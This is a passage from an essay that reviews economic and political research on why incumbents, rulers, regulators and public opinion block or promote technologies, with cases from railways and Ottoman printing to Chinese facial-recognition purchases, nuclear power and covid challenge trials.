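| Democracy | One point on a ten-point scale | +0.13 |
| Military rule | Military instead of civilian government | −1.19 |
| Independent legislature | One step on a scale from 0 to 3 | −0.35 |
| Effective courts | One point on a ten-point scale | +0.09 |

For the 14 technologies measured in logarithms, an effect of −1.19 means about 70 per cent less use. All four effects have the predicted sign. The result for legislatures is the most informative, because people usually count an independent legislature as a sign of good government. If well-governed countries adopted every technology faster, that effect would probably have been positive.

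Comin and Hobijn put the effect of lobbies at about half of the observed variation in how far technologies with a close predecessor had spread. This figure is easy to misread, because their whole regression, which also includes income, schooling and electricity, explains only about a quarter of the variation across all the technologies after allowing for differences between technologies and periods. In the version without the five-year lag, each extra point on the democracy measure is associated with 0.11 less diffusion of technologies without a close predecessor. For technologies with a close predecessor, an additional positive effect of 0.13 barely outweighs this. The study therefore supports the claim that institutions affect the two groups differently more strongly than the claim that democracies adopt telephones much faster.

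Some of the results are also fragile. The measure of courts dates from 1980 to 1983, but the study applies it to two centuries. The effect of courts is also no longer statistically significant under stricter assumptions about the errors. When the analysis uses only changes over time within each country, the effects of democracy and military rule fall by more than half and lose significance, while the effect of the legislature remains significant.

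If Olson is right, incumbents should be more effective when there are few of them. Comin and Hobijn repeated the test counting only predecessors with high fixed costs, such as railways and telegraph networks, which tend to have few owners. The results were nearly the same. But only three technologies (ring spindles, radio and television) changed groups, so the study provides little evidence on whether concentration matters.

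Their history of the telephone in Japan shows what such obstruction looked like. Japan had caught up with France in telephones per person by the early 1930s. Then a military government took over, and domestic manufacturers who had mastered the older telegraph equipment lobbied it to keep out foreign investment, which had brought in newer technology. The gap with France opened again and didn't close until 1960. (A world war and its aftermath must account for some of that, although France suffered badly too.)

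The design can't show whether it was incumbent firms that obstructed a technology. Workers who feared for their jobs, or rulers who feared for their power, may also find it easier to block technologies under some institutions than others. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge both possibilities and note that their data include only one labour-saving technology, industrial robots.

More importantly for restraint, the study measures incumbents delaying useful technologies, so it doesn't show that the same power keeps harmful ones in use. A firm that defends an existing product may have an easier task, because it only needs the government to do nothing. But the maker of a harmful product also faces victims, lawsuits and alarmed scientists, which a telegraph company never did. Testing this requires evidence from harmful products, such as leaded petrol and the CFCs made by DuPont.

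### When an elite blocks, taxes or adopts an innovation

Incumbents oppose only some innovations. *The political reception of innovations* (2022), by the political scientist Jeffry Frieden and the economist Arthur Silve, models which ones they oppose. In the model, an elite owns the country's existing assets and controls its taxes and regulations. The elite judges an innovation by its effect on the return on those assets and by how much tax it will yield.

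In simplified form, the elite's income is rK + φT, where K is the amount of its old assets that the innovation affects, r is the return on them, T is the tax collected from the innovation, and φ is the share of that tax that reaches the elite. Suppose a new factory system would cut landowners' income by $30 million and yield $40 million in tax. If the landowners receive all the tax, they gain $10 million and allow the factories. If half the tax is spent on schools and roads, they lose $10 million and block the factories. An elite that must share the revenue with the public may therefore be more hostile to a rival innovation than one that can keep it all.

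Six features of the innovation affect the decision:

| Feature | Why it matters to the elite |
|---|---|
| Easy to copy | The elite can take the innovation over and run it |
| Helps or competes with the elite's assets | The elite wants more of a helpful innovation and less of a rival one |
| Broad or narrow in its effects | A broad innovation affects more of the elite's assets, which raises the stakes |
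| Tied to one place | Its owners can't escape a tax by moving abroad |
| Easy to hide | A ban or heavy tax drives it underground |
| Large fixed costs | Few competitors can enter, so whoever controls it can earn high profits |

The model has four possible outcomes. The elite may appropriate the innovation, running it themselves and keeping competitors out. They may leave it to others and tax it. They may block it, for example with a prohibitive tax. Or they may encourage it with low taxes and open entry, or even a subsidy.

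Mining shows how the outcome can change over time. A poor country that can't run a modern mine usually lets foreign companies run it and taxes them. Frieden and Silve observe that once local people have learned the technology, the government tends to nationalise the mine. The Suez and Panama canals followed the same pattern.

### Railways in China and Argentina

The model's clearest illustration is the railway, which the Chinese government blocked and the Argentine government encouraged. A foreign merchant built a demonstration line in Beijing in 1865, and the imperial government had it torn up. Eleven years later, foreign merchants opened a ten-mile line near Shanghai, and within a year the viceroy ordered that one dismantled too. Argentina got its first railway in 1857, and by 1914 its network was about as extensive as Britain's.

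Most of the six features were much the same in both countries. Railways had broad effects because they changed the cost of moving almost everything, so both elites had a lot at stake. Nobody can hide a railway or move it abroad, so either government could tax or ban railways effectively. Their very high fixed costs would normally tempt an elite to run them itself. But much of the expertise and money was foreign, which made railways hard to copy at first, so taking them over was not yet realistic.

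The big difference was whether railways helped or hurt the people in charge. Argentina's landowners could sell their wheat and beef in Europe if they could get them from the pampas to a port. In China, railways would have let foreign goods into local markets, which Frieden and Silve think would have damaged the elite's own businesses. Comin and Hobijn emphasise the owners of river boats and the officials who profited from the shipping of the provinces' tribute rice by boat. By the end of the century, China had 829 kilometres of track according to Comin and Hobijn, or 292 miles (470 kilometres) according to Frieden and Silve. Spain, a far smaller country, had many times more than either figure.

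The comparison may be too neat. China had recently lost two wars to European powers, so its officials had reason to fear foreign railways even if they owned no boats. Anyone who already knows that the elite blocked an innovation can also easily conclude that it was a rival. Chinese landowners might have profited from sending grain by rail, as Argentine landowners did. A proper test would require classifying each innovation before looking at what happened to it.

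Frieden and Silve's example of banking in medieval and early modern Germany partly avoids this problem, because the same activity first helped local elites and later competed with them. Catholic doctrine forbade Christians to lend at interest, so Jewish bankers provided a service that local elites couldn't. After the Reformation loosened those restrictions in Protestant areas, Christian financiers there had an incentive to get rid of Jewish competitors, and persecution of Jews became more likely.

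The model treats the elite as united and leaves out culture and the fear of losing power. According to the paper, it also probably doesn't cover military technology well. In the model, the elite's income doesn't depend on harm to bystanders, so the elite would encourage a poisonous product that raised the value of its assets, and would restrain the product only if the poison began to cost it money.

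### Why organised industries often lose

One objection to this view is that governments regularly impose rules that industries hate. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) collects several versions of this objection. One contributor, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, oversaw federal regulations in the Obama administration and flatly rejects Stigler's claim. In 2014, for example, the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although carmakers strongly opposed the rule and officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein thinks officials adopt most such rules because they believe the benefits exceed the costs. He was one of those officials and may be generous about their motives, but the department did impose the camera rule against the industry's wishes.

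Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, makes a more limited criticism in the same collection. He thinks industries often resist new regulation and fail, as they did with the consumer laws of the early twentieth century and the labour laws of the 1930s. Their influence is greater afterwards, when an agency works out the details and the industry is the group that stays involved. This fits Olson's argument fairly well, because the public may pay attention to a scandal for a few months but rarely to ten years of technical hearings.

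Defenders of the industry view can reply that "industry" is seldom one group. Sunstein himself says that a rule that is costly for coal companies benefits firms that sell gas or solar power. A carmaker that already fits cameras might like a law that forces its cheaper rivals to do so. Large firms may also favour rules with high fixed costs. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman thinks established drug companies are far better able than small innovators to bear the cost of proving that new medicines work, and that the banking rules of 2010 drove many small banks out of the market. When large AI companies ask for regulation, people likewise suspect them of seeking an advantage over smaller rivals.

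Susan Dudley, who held Sunstein's post under President George W. Bush, cites an old story about bootleggers and Baptists. In the American South, Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly supported them because the ban eliminated their legal competition. A politician could then please both groups while talking only about morality. Dudley suspects something similar happened when carmakers endorsed tighter fuel standards in 2009, since a national rule helped them avoid a patchwork of state rules.

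This is a good reply, but it can explain too much, because almost every rule helps some firm and someone who looks for a winner afterwards will probably find one. Peltzman's experience with trucking shows the difficulty. In 1971 he worked on a White House plan to remove regulations that kept freight prices high. Railways and their customers stood to gain but hardly lobbied for it, while truckers and their union lobbied hard against it. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the planners that nearly every member had truckers in his district and that the plan had to be dropped.

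Four years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years Congress had enacted all of it. The industries were as divided in 1971 as they were in 1975. Peltzman thinks the difference was that inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and Congress was tired of paying billions of dollars to cover a bankrupt railway's losses.

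## The view that rulers block what threatens them and spread what strengthens them

Ford's change of mind about trucking reform suggests that a politician's own prospects can matter more than what industries want. Some scholars therefore focus on rulers, who in their view judge a new technology by whether it will help or hurt their chances of staying in office.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that some governments kept out technologies that would have made their countries richer and given them more to tax, because rulers feared that the innovations would make them lose power. They call this the political replacement effect.

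A ruler who stood to lose only income could allow the technology and tax the people who profit from it. But he can't collect taxes after losing power, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate him then. In an earlier paper, *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson use this point against the industry view. The Luddites, English textile workers who attacked machines, lost their livelihoods but had no power to stop mechanisation. Britain's landowners could have stopped it, but they expected to stay in power, so they had little reason to block factories.

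### How a ruler decides

In each period of the model, the ruler first decides whether to adopt an innovation that would raise the country's output. Chance then determines the cost of replacing him, which tends to be lower if he has adopted the innovation, because economic change causes turbulence. The citizens see the cost and decide whether to keep him. A new ruler always adopts the innovation, since he faces no challenge until the next period. Whoever ends up in power collects the taxes.

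Suppose power is worth 100 to the ruler without the innovation and 120 with it. He multiplies each figure by his chance of keeping power in that case and picks the option with the larger result. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Ruler's situation | If he blocks | If he adopts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly safe, but only if nothing changes | 90% of 100 = 90 | 70% of 120 = 84 | Block |
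| Entrenched | 95% of 100 = 95 | 93% of 120 = 111.6 | Adopt |
| Facing strong rivals | 30% of 100 = 30 | 30% of 120 = 36 | Adopt |
| Facing foreign invasion if he falls behind | 60% of 100 = 60 | 70% of 120 = 84 | Adopt |

Rulers are most likely to block an innovation when they face a middling level of political competition, because they have some security to protect but could lose power in an upheaval. Entrenched rulers have little to fear from the innovation, and rulers with strong rivals have little security to lose. A foreign threat can lead a ruler to allow the innovation, because blocking it then becomes dangerous too.

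In the working paper of the same title, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) derive these chances from μ, the ruler's head start over his challengers. The innovation multiplies output by α, and the ruler's head start is γ times as large if he blocks it. His chance of keeping power is ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, with both kept between 0 and 1. The α − 1 is subtracted because citizens know that a new ruler would bring in the innovation, which gives them a reason to replace one who blocks it.

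If α is 1.2 and γ is 3, a ruler with a head start (μ) of 0.2 has a 70 per cent chance of keeping power if he adopts and 90 per cent if he blocks, so he blocks, as in the first row of the table. With no head start, he has a 50 per cent chance if he adopts and 30 per cent if he blocks, so he adopts in order to survive. With a head start of 0.5, he can't lose power either way, and he adopts for the extra tax. For these values of α and γ, he blocks only if μ is between one-sixth and one-third.

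Rulers also block more when power brings them income that doesn't depend on technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. Suppose adopting a technology would cut a ruler's chance of keeping power from 90 to 78 per cent, and power is worth 100 to him without the technology and 120 with it. He adopts, because his expected value is 93.6 if he adopts and 90 if he blocks. If power also brings him 50 in land rents, those figures become 132.6 and 135, so he blocks, because adopting would put the rents at risk without raising them.

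### Railways in 1850

Acemoglu and Robinson's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century Europe. In 1850 the Russian empire had 501 kilometres of railway and the Habsburg empire had 1,357, according to *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*. Germany had 5,856, Britain 9,797 and the United States 14,518.

Poverty and distance must explain part of the gap, but some opponents of railways gave political reasons. The finance minister of Tsar Nicholas I complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel" and a restless spirit. The Habsburg emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Both empires changed course after a shock. After Russia lost the Crimean War, Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, began a large programme of railway building and freed the serfs. The Habsburgs began promoting industry after the revolution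 of 1848.

The Russian rulers' fears were reasonable. Industry brought workers together in cities, and strikes in 1902 and 1903 preceded the revolution of 1905. On this account, Nicholas judged the risk correctly from his own point of view, but his subjects suffered greatly as a result.

The railway figures are weaker evidence than they look. They compare the networks in 1850, a year before the opening of the line between St Petersburg and Moscow, which Nicholas had approved in 1842 and which roughly doubled Russia's network. Germany is a bigger problem for the argument. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute its later industrial growth to the security of its landed nobles, who allied with industrialists, but they date that security to the second half of the century. Before then, by their account, Prussian officials distrusted railways and feared socialism. Yet Germany had built more than ten times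 as much track as Russia by 1850. It then consisted of dozens of separate states, and competition among them may have mattered more than how safe any one ruler felt.

A ruler's security is also hard to judge without looking at what he did. Ottoman sultans and Chinese emperors look entrenched, so the model seems to predict that they would welcome new technology. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that they were insecure. Rival groups deposed and beheaded many sultans, and in 1807 soldiers and religious leaders overthrew Selim III after he tried to modernise the army and its finances. China's Qing rulers were Manchu conquerors who governed a Han majority and faced persistent unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson may be right, but someone who already knew that the Qing had torn up railways would be tempted to look for signs of weakness. Tearing up railways also fits Frieden and Silve's explanation, in which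 railways threatened the elite's businesses.

The model does help explain how foreign competition affects a government. Dafoe stresses that Japan's rulers changed their policy after American warships arrived, but they also reorganised the country in a way that kept power in few hands. They abolished the powers of the great lords, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government, and copied Prussia's constitution, which gave the appearance of representative government. If they had cared only about national strength, they would have had less reason to control who gained from it.

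### Ottoman printing

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, try to explain why the Ottoman government welcomed firearms but resisted the printing press. The Ottomans learned about firearms in the 1380s, and their elite infantry, the Janissaries, began to use them within a few decades. But nearly three centuries passed between Gutenberg's press and the first officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic script.

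In their model, the sultan's revenue depends on the size of the economy and the share he can collect. He can collect more when people believe he has a right to rule, because fewer evade taxes and he spends less on enforcement. Religious scholars supplied much of this legitimacy by giving the Friday sermon in his name and interpreting the law. In the sixteenth century, one chief jurist ruled that a tithe, nominally a tenth of the crop, could lawfully be as much as half.

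The scholars' authority depended on teaching by word of mouth. A student traditionally had to read a text aloud to a teacher and show that he understood it before he could pass it on. Printing would have let people learn from books without a scholar's approval. Guns, by contrast, strengthened the army, which conquered new territory and collected taxes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a sultan collects 20 per cent of an economy worth 100. Printing would raise the economy to 110 but weaken the scholars so much that he could collect only 17 per cent, so his revenue would fall from 20 to 18.7. Guns would also raise the economy to 110 but let him collect 22 per cent, or 24.2. He therefore buys the guns and restricts the press, although both would make the economy larger.

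Ease of enforcement also matters. Forbidding a script is easier than checking every title, and Ottoman minorities could print as long as they avoided Arabic characters. Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians did so in the 1560s. These presses are good evidence that the Ottomans didn't lack the skill to print.

Coşgel and his co-authors think that European rulers let printing spread because they relied less on the Church. Universities had broken the Church's hold on books by the thirteenth century, and a printer who met resistance could move to another state. By 1480, more than 110 places had working presses. Rulers still censored books they disliked, and the Paris scribes' guild delayed printing there for 20 years. In the Ottoman Empire, the scholars lost much of their standing in the seventeenth century through corruption and favouritism,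 and the sultans came to rely more on provincial notables. That made printing less of a threat, and in the 1720s the sultan gave İbrahim Müteferrika permission to print in Turkish.

The argument depends heavily on whether there was a ban. Many histories describe decrees of 1485 and 1515, the second of which supposedly made printing punishable by death, but nobody has produced either. A Turkish historian pointed out in 1916 that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to early modern Europeans, from whom nineteenth-century Ottomans and later historians adopted it. Schwartz argues that the surviving sources don't support a ban (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). She also argues that European scholars were looking for a way to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. According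 to the blog post *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009), the historian John-Paul Ghobrial suggests that one early report described limits on what non-Muslims could print.

Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge that the decrees are doubtful but still think printing was severely restricted. They cite Müteferrika's permission, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again, and the absence of Arabic-script books from Istanbul's presses before then. The wording of the permission is weak evidence of a law, and low demand could explain the absence of books. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at 2 or 3 per cent even around 1800. A press in Aleppo was also printing Christian books in Arabic from 1706, about twenty years before the permission.

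The small number of books printed afterwards also suggests that demand was weak. Müteferrika printed only 17 books before he fell ill in 1743, and others added just 16 by the end of the century. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. The permission excluded religious books, which probably had the largest market, so Müteferrika's sales don't show how well an unrestricted press would have done. But Ottoman presses printed 278 books in the decade after 1831, when religious books were legal, and only 22 per cent of them were religious. By then there were probably also more readers and more state support.

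The contrast between guns and printing therefore fits the ruler view, but it doesn't show that the sultans deliberately held printing back. A record of a Muslim printer being prosecuted, or of a request to open a press being rejected, would be much better evidence than a decree that no one has found.

### When a government wants the technology

Rulers can also promote a technology because it keeps them in power. Weapons are the most familiar example, but surveillance is a better test of this view because a government can use it against its own citizens even when no foreign rival threatens it.

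The numbers from the ruler's table apply here too. Suppose a ruler has a 70 per cent chance of keeping power, and power is worth 100. A surveillance system raises his chance to 80 per cent, but its cost and the fear it causes reduce the value of power to 95. Buying it raises his expected payoff from 70 to 76, even though it makes the country poorer.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, looked for this kind of demand in China. They used news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and matched them by place and time with local police contracts for facial recognition, drawn from a database of nearly three million government purchases. In 2018, for example, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

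When unrest in a prefecture (a district below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and departments that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers.

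Something else, such as a local boom, might cause both protests and police spending, so Beraja and his co-authors used weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can disrupt a protest but has no obvious effect on a police budget. The estimate then rose to between 0.35 and 0.38, but it depends on how the statistical method randomly splits the data. Over 100 random splits, the median estimate was 0.24, so the size of the effect looks uncertain, though its direction looks fairly secure.

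They also tested whether the technology reduced protests. Weather that normally brought people out to protest had a smaller effect where police had already bought more facial recognition. They found no such difference for facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably wasn't just due to richer or more modern cities having fewer protests.

Police demand then helped the industry grow. The study counts a police contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter, which is only a proxy for motive. Within two years of winning their first such contract, firms had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for private customers, and had become about three times as likely to start exporting. The contracts gave them money and access to government data, such as street-camera footage,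 for training their systems.

This feedback helps the view explain how rulers spread technologies as well as why they block them. A regime that feels threatened buys a technology, the purchases improve it, and the improved version helps the regime further. Beraja and his co-authors don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### Exporting surveillance

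If rulers want surveillance for their own safety, insecure governments elsewhere should want it too. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related technology made between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Autocracies tend to be poorer, and poor countries buy less of every kind of advanced technology. The study therefore compares each country's purchases of surveillance AI with its purchases of other advanced products, such as robots. By this measure, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, but no more likely to buy it from the United States.

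The timing of purchases is better evidence of motive. An autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when its unrest was one standard deviation higher, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. The lowest estimate is only marginally significant. Purchases did not rise in the years before or after, and mature democracies did not show this pattern. Purchases of Chinese weapons also followed unrest, but purchases of other advanced Chinese products did not.

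The evidence that the technology kept autocrats in power is much weaker. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of AI during unrest, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported little. With so few cases, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in nine. Elections also became less fair in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline probably both came from a government's wider effort to tighten control.

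Their data also show how little a seller's restraint may achieve. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had adopted policies against some of these sales, the earliest in 2018. The tilt in China's exports was already there before 2018, though smaller, so it did not begin with American companies leaving the market. A government that wanted surveillance had other suppliers. (The data come largely from company announcements, so secret deals are missing, and some of the recorded systems may serve mainly to catch ordinary criminals.)

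### Whose safety counts

A ruler who restrains a technology for his own safety may also protect the public, but only by coincidence. When the Tokugawa shoguns suppressed gunmaking, the main threat to them came from great lords with their own armies, according to Acemoglu and Robinson. Fewer guns may well have suited ordinary Japanese too. Francis I's refusal to approve a railway also made him feel safer but left his subjects poorer.

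This kind of restraint is often selective. A government that fears encrypted messaging may ban it for citizens but use it itself, and one that buys facial recognition for the police may object if protesters use it to identify officers. Such a government mostly cares who has the technology, so it would be a mistake to class it as for or against the technology itself. The same is true of governments that want advanced AI for themselves while limiting everyone else's access.

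In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, innovations benefit society, so it needs an extension to cover harmful ones. Suppose a profitable but poisonous product would raise the value of holding power from 100 to 120, and the ruler has a 70 per cent chance of keeping power without it. If nobody blames him for the poisoning, he allows the product however many people it kills, because his expected value is 84 with it and 70 without it. If blame lowers his chance to 50 per cent, the product's expected value falls to 60 and he bans it. He would be indifferent at about 58 per cent, so the victims and their allies have to lower his chance by roughly 12 percentage points to get a ban. Elections, a free press and the right to protest make that easier. A ruler who can use facial recognition to find protest organisers may never face that loss.

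## The view that norms, scientists and the public can stop a valuable technology

Opponents can sometimes stop a technology without threatening a ruler. If scientists refuse to study it, or a regulator refuses to approve it, it may never get far enough for a ruler to care. People who emphasise norms think this has happened much more often than the other three views predict, and to technologies worth a great deal of money.

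### A catalogue of abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas has made the broadest attempt to collect such cases. In comments on an online forum, he describes a list of about 160 candidates in which people delayed a technology, held it back or abandoned it after development. Sometimes a government acted alone, sometimes several parties coordinated, and sometimes outsiders imposed the restraint. Maas rates each case by how strong the restraint was and how far its lessons might apply to advanced AI, but he calls the ratings subjective and warns that many cases need much more study.

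The examples in Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog vary widely. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust", and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Maas finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases. In the others, the reason was cost, doubt about whether the technology would work, political instability or diplomatic haggling.

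Closer study would probably rule out some of the cases. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to drivers who thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. But the batteries of the time were heavy and soon ran down, which would have hurt sales anyway. He also lists Project Westford, an American plan to protect radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles in orbit, but communications satellites soon made it unnecessary.

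Even if three-quarters of the cases on the list were excluded, the remaining 40 would be more than enough to refute the claim that useful technologies always spread. But they wouldn't show how often restraint succeeds, because that would also require a list of technologies that people tried and failed to restrain.

Maas has since widened the search to older societies. In *No True Scotland* (2026), he objects to the habit of dismissing premodern cases as irrelevant. If historians count only the societies that followed the usual path as properly technological, he argues, no evidence could disprove the theory that all such societies converge. Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, gives a reason to expect convergence anyway. There may be a vast number of possible technologies but only a few useful ones, and inventors may be able to reach those by many routes.

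Maas's *Technically Lost* (2026) also gives some evidence against permanent restraint. Maas looked for technologies that were lost and never recovered or matched, and found only one, an early electronic music machine called the Electronium. But skills and factories can disappear within little more than a decade after production ends. American weapons makers forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, and had to work it out again in the early 2000s. So a government that stops production can't count on the technology being lost for good, but it may make the technology hard to produce again for years.

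### Solar geoengineering

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, has studied fewer cases in more detail. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, wrote up three of them in 2023. He and his colleagues looked for promising examples, so these cases can't show how common restraint is either. (Others that they listed but didn't investigate include airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans, according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.)

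| Technology | Who stood to gain | Who held it back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Large countries, or the world as a whole | Climate scientists and environmental groups | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Electricity users and people who breathe polluted air | Protesters, voters and regulators | Up to tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of lives a year in a single country |
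| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | Drug companies and the public | Ethics boards and drug regulators | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives |

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with fine particles sprayed into the stratosphere. Heninger's case study, one of three titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year. The benefit would be avoiding most of the damage from climate change. He estimates that side effects, such as reduced solar power and possibly slower crop growth, would cost about $100 billion a year or less. These figures depend on the method working roughly as hoped, which nobody has tested at a useful scale.

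Until 2006 climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. The taboo had worked because the field was small and a few prestigious people set its standards. The same conditions made it easy for one of them to end it. AI already has far too many researchers for a similar taboo to work.

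Opponents then turned to outdoor experiments. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and governments that follow their advice rarely fund research on it. Environmental groups also campaign against proposed tests. AEI's *The promise of geoengineering* describes projects in Sweden and California that organisers cancelled after such a backlash. Governments won't deploy the technology without evidence that it is safe, but opponents block the experiments that could provide that evidence.

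The restraint is incomplete and may not last. An American start-up released a few grams of sulphur from balloons in Mexico in 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that supporters of solar geoengineering increasingly present it as an emergency remedy. Governments also lose little by waiting, since the particles would cool the planet within months or years and the worst effects of warming are still to come.

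### Nuclear power

The history of nuclear power is more informative because countries with access to the same technology made different choices. Heninger's second study for AI Impacts compares four of these countries. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, under a plan its government announced after the 1973 oil crisis without public or parliamentary debate. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94 per cent of voters rejected them in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident.

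Germany also decided to close its reactors after Fukushima and shut the last in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They put the benefit from avoided waste and accident risk at $0.2 billion.

American protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s but never won a national ban. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Since 1978, American companies have started and finished only two reactors.

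Heninger estimates what the United States gave up by supposing that, under better rules, nuclear power could replace coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, at $20 less per megawatt-hour. That would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 deaths from pollution. But by 2022 the country got twice as much of its electricity from gas as from coal. If nuclear power replaced gas instead, Heninger estimates a much smaller benefit, with hardly any direct saving and about 2,000 deaths prevented.

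Nuclear accidents shaped opinion for decades, although the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation at Fukushima. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power, but gradually and with little news coverage. Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* He notes that opponents still cite old disasters, but he can't tell how much the memories cause the opposition. People who dislike nuclear power for other reasons would also mention Chernobyl, because everyone remembers it.

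Korzekwa thinks that blocking reactors also kept them expensive. For many products, each doubling of the total number built cuts the cost per unit by a constant fraction. If the fraction is 20 per cent, going from 10 plants to 80 takes three doublings and nearly halves the cost of a plant (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A country that stops at 10 doesn't get that saving, and the high cost discourages it from building more. Nuclear costs seem to have fallen in this way until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to limit both construction and small experiments with new designs.

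### Why American reactors became so expensive

Heninger blames safety regulation for the ninefold rise in costs, but he does not settle what motivated it. Activists may have pushed for strict rules to stop nuclear power, or the regulator may have had no reason to care whether anyone built plants.

Others think regulation was only part of the problem. A study quoted by the Hacker News commenter epistasis found that the cost of the containment building, which encloses the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The main cause was falling productivity on the building site, which in recent American plants was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry expected. This evidence concerns one part of the plant and mostly covers years after the rise that Heninger describes. Regulation can also lower productivity, because workers get less done when they have to wait for engineers to redesign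 something to meet a new rule.

Even AIER (2026), a free-market institute, blames technological complexity as well as the government. The industry has also often promised too much. According to Cato Institute (2025), the American and British governments launched reactor programmes in the 2000s based on claims that new designs would cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt of capacity and take at most four years to build. Heninger lists later American estimates of about $7,000 to $12,500 per kilowatt.

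South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so reactors don't have to be as expensive as they are in the United States. But South Korea has built the same designs repeatedly with experienced crews, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. Regulation probably explains a good part of the rise in American costs in the 1970s and less of what happened to them later. If so, abolishing the rules today would recover only some of the value that Heninger counts as forgone.

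### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to it, which takes far fewer people and about two months. During the covid pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in one. Researchers ran a covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

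In his third study for AI Impacts, Heninger attributes the delay mainly to institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether medical research is ethical. Congress created the American system in 1974 after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis and experiments in which researchers gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children. The boards have approved dozens of challenge trials for other diseases, so they slow these trials without forbidding them.

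A board's incentives favour refusal. It rarely shares the credit for a discovery, but it may become infamous if it approves something that goes wrong. It doesn't have to justify a refusal, and researchers can't appeal. Suppose a trial has a 99 per cent chance of going well, which earns the board 1 unit of credit, and a 1 per cent chance of killing a volunteer, which brings 200 units of blame. Approval is worth 0.99 − 2, or about −1, to the board and refusal is worth 0, so the board refuses however many lives a faster vaccine would save.

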